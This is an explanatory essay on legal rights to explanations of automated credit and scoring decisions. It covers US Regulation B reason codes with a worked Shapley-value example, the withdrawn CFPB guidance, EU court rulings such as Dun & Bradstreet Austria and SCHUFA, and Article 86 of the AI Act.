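In November 2019 the programmer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his limit on Apple's new credit card was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was higher. He said Apple's staff blamed the algorithm and could not explain the difference. New York's Department of Financial Services opened an inquiry into Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card.

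The department published its findings in March 2021. It had analyzed data on nearly 400,000 applicants from New York and found no evidence of unlawful discrimination against women. When it asked about the individual complaints, the bank could name the factors behind each decision, such as credit scores, income, existing debt and missed payments. Spouses who shared their finances could still have different credit histories. However, the department criticized the bank for poor customer service and a lack of transparency.

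So the bank had an answer, a list of factors, that its customers could not get. The list falls short of explaining why one limit was 20 times another, but it was enough for a regulator asking whether sex had affected the decisions.

### How a US lender produces its reasons

In the United States, a lender that refuses someone credit must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B. Saying that the applicant "did not reach the qualifying score" is not enough. The official commentary on the rule says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. It also allows a lender to name a factor, such as "length of employment", without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant.

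A lender using a complex model can get these reasons from attribution scores. The lender picks a comparison group, calculates how much each input moved the applicant's score away from that group's, and ranks the inputs that lowered the score. Each input has a standard phrase, called a reason code, and the lender prints the phrases for the top-ranked inputs.

The second lender's network gave a score of 1 to an applicant who earned $40,000, owed $20,000 and had spent one year in the job. The lender requires 5. It might compare her with an average applicant, who earns $50,000, owes $10,000 and has three years in the job, and whom the network gives a score of 20. Or it might compare her with people it only just approved. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of these. One kind is just like her but earns $50,000 and scores 5, and the other is just like her but has seven years in the job and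 scores 6. The Shapley values are:

| Compared with | Income | Debt | Years in job | Total | First reason on the notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The average applicant | −5.3 | −13.8 | +0.2 | −19 | Amount of debt |
| People just approved | −2.0 | 0 | −2.5 | −4.5 | Length of employment |

(The first total differs slightly from the sum because of rounding.)

Both rows use the same model, applicant and attribution method. The first shows why she scored lower than a typical applicant, who owes half as much as she does. The second shows why she scored lower than people who barely passed and owe the same amount she does. Regulation B's commentary accepts either comparison, and any other method that gives substantially similar results.

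The comparison can also matter for a readable formula. If the first lender's barely approved applicants average $60,000 in income, $30,000 in debt and two years in the job, the refused applicant is 4 points behind them on income and 3 points ahead on debt. Compared with the average applicant, she is furthest behind on debt.

A lender that uses a network has further choices to make. The commentary was written with points systems in mind, where every factor has its own score. A network has no such scores until an attribution method creates them, and methods differ in how they fill in missing inputs and how they divide an effect among inputs that act together. The order of the reasons also depends on how the lender groups inputs. If three inputs about card balances each took off 2 points and income took off 5, income would come first on a list of single inputs, but "card balances" would come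 first if the lender added the three together.

A valid reason can also be bad advice. "Length of employment" suggests that the applicant should stay in her job, but another year there would lower her score. Lenders can prevent this problem by constraining the model during training so that more years in a job never lower a score.

### The withdrawn guidance on complex models

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending in the United States, said in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders must give specific reasons even if their algorithm is too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. Lenders could not use an algorithm that kept them from giving accurate reasons. The CFPB also warned that after-the-fact explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation, which may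 be impossible with models that are harder to interpret. In a second circular, in 2023, it told lenders not to choose the closest reason on the government's sample form if it did not reflect the real one.

Neither circular is in force. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, and still did in June 2026. The bureau withdrew dozens of other documents at the same time. According to NCLC's *Federal Agency Interpretation*, a page from a consumer law centre, it withdrew 67 of them because its policy is now generally not to issue guidance, and it did not dispute their content.

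The duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it did not depend on the circulars. But lenders no longer have an official statement that a model's complexity does not excuse them from this duty, or that they must check their explanations against the model.

### A ten-euro phone contract in Vienna

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union gave the fullest judicial account of what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The phone company relied on an automated credit assessment by the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

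CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. Under Article 15(1)(h), anyone subject to such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK this information, and the company challenged the order in court. CK already had a score and a statement that the company had given certain social and demographic facts about her "equal weighting". The company argued that trade secrecy meant it owed her nothing more.

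In October 2019 the court found this insufficient, and its decision became final. The company provided nothing further. CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce the decision, but the city declined, saying the company had already done enough. She then sued, and a Vienna court noticed that the information the company had given her indicated very good credit, while the assessment behind the original refusal had found her unable to afford €10 a month.

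The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what information CK would need. His list included the personal data the company had used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her on each factor, and the ranges within which different people get the same value. He also wanted her to see a list of scores the company had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this. The court then asked the Court of Justice whether EU law required this much disclosure.

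The Court of Justice ruled that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, and it had to let her understand which of her data the company had used. It is meant to let a person contest the decision, which she can hardly do without knowing the reasons for it.

A company cannot meet this duty merely by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise or intelligible enough. The judges made much the same distinction as the one between a trace and a reason. The table of the loan network's twelve weights would probably not satisfy them. They added that a company must explain its calculation even when it is complicated.

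They also suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which Wachter and colleagues had proposed in 2017 partly with the GDPR in mind. It suits an opaque model well, because a company can produce it without understanding how the model works internally. But the ruling does not specify which changes the company has to report. The loan network's owner could truthfully tell the refused applicant that $10,000 more income would have been enough, without mentioning that another year in her job would count against her.

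The words "actually applied" are the most demanding part of the ruling. They amount to a legal requirement that an explanation be faithful to how the decision was made, so a merely plausible one would not be enough. The owner of a points system can meet the requirement by describing the points. The owner of a large neural network can describe the training procedure and the inputs, but usually cannot state the principles that the network learned. It is unclear whether counterfactuals would fill that gap, since they describe the model's behavior around one case but reveal little about how the model reaches its output. The judgment does not identify the kind of model that assessed CK, but "equal weighting" sounds like a simple formula, in which case the problem was unlikely to arise.

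### How the Court weighed trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied access to information when it would reveal a business secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that this rule conflicts with the GDPR. Trade secrets and other people's data count against disclosure, but they cannot justify refusing all information, and no country can decide in advance which interest prevails.

A company that objects must give the supposedly protected information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. CK might therefore never see the other customers' scores the expert listed, but a judge could use them to check whether the company was telling the truth. The Court also addressed the contradiction that the Vienna court had found, ruling that if the real assessment differed from the one CK received, the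 company had to explain how it had reached the real one.

This is a good remedy for secrecy. It would also help against the kind of disguised classifier that fooled LIME and SHAP, provided the authority tests the model itself and doesn't rely on the owner's explanations of it. With a deep network, though, the judge would receive the same weights the company's engineers already have and would know no better than they do why the score was low.

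### Later European decisions

In a 2023 case about the German agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice largely stopped credit agencies from avoiding all this by arguing that they only calculate a score and somebody else makes the decision. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that a score is itself an automated decision if the business that receives it "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to deal with someone. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* describes an agency that had told a person it did no automated decision-making. An Austrian court disagreed and ordered the agency to explain the procedure and principles it had applied.

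In September 2025, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated Credit Scoring Under Scrutiny in Europe*, Austria's data protection authority prohibited the credit agency KSV1870 from scoring a complainant for automated decisions without consent. Around the same time, Hamburg's authority fined a financial company €492,000. The company had automatically rejected credit card applications, some from people with good credit, and had not given adequate reasons when applicants asked.

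### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR's right does not cover decisions that a person makes with a system's help, for example when a loan officer considers a score before deciding. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is meant to cover such cases. It gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The organisation that used the system has to provide these explanations, even if another company built the system.

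The right applies only under the conditions set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. The system must be listed as high-risk in the Act's Annex III and not be for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. EU law must not already provide the same right, so CK would still have had to rely on the GDPR.

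In *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for the Austrian government, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) say that Annex III of the EU AI Act includes systems for credit scoring, hiring and dismissal, school admissions, public benefits, and the pricing of health and life insurance, but not systems for detecting financial fraud. They argue that Article 86 covers any use of a system's output that is liable to influence the decision substantially. They concede that the SCHUFA ruling removed much of the need for a separate right to an explanation, because it widened the one in the GDPR.

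People have formally had a right to an explanation under Article 86 since 2 August 2026, but the rules that determine which systems it covers do not yet apply. A few days before that date, an amendment came into force, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which left Article 86 and its date unchanged but postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the postponed rules include those that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, which now apply from 2 December 2027. Until then, a company could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain.

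Older systems may be exempt for longer. The amended Act applies to high-risk systems in use before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Read literally, this would let a bank keep using a scoring model from 2027 without owing anyone an explanation under Article 86, as long as it did not change the design significantly.

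### Whether courts have met deep networks

In Houston and Wisconsin, the method was kept secret from the people seeking a reason, though specialists could probably have understood it if it had been disclosed. Dun & Bradstreet also claimed secrecy, and Goldman Sachs named its factors once a regulator asked. None of these disputes was about an owner who had disclosed everything and still could not explain the result. But these are a few prominent cases, mostly about credit, and they cannot show how often courts deal with deep networks.

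Face recognition is the obvious place to look for exceptions, because modern systems generally use such networks. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), New York police had used face recognition software to identify a robbery suspect, Francisco Arteaga, from a surveillance image. A New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give the defence information about the software, including its design and error rates. The defence wanted to know how reliable the match was. Error rates help to answer that, but they would not show why the software had picked out Arteaga's photograph.
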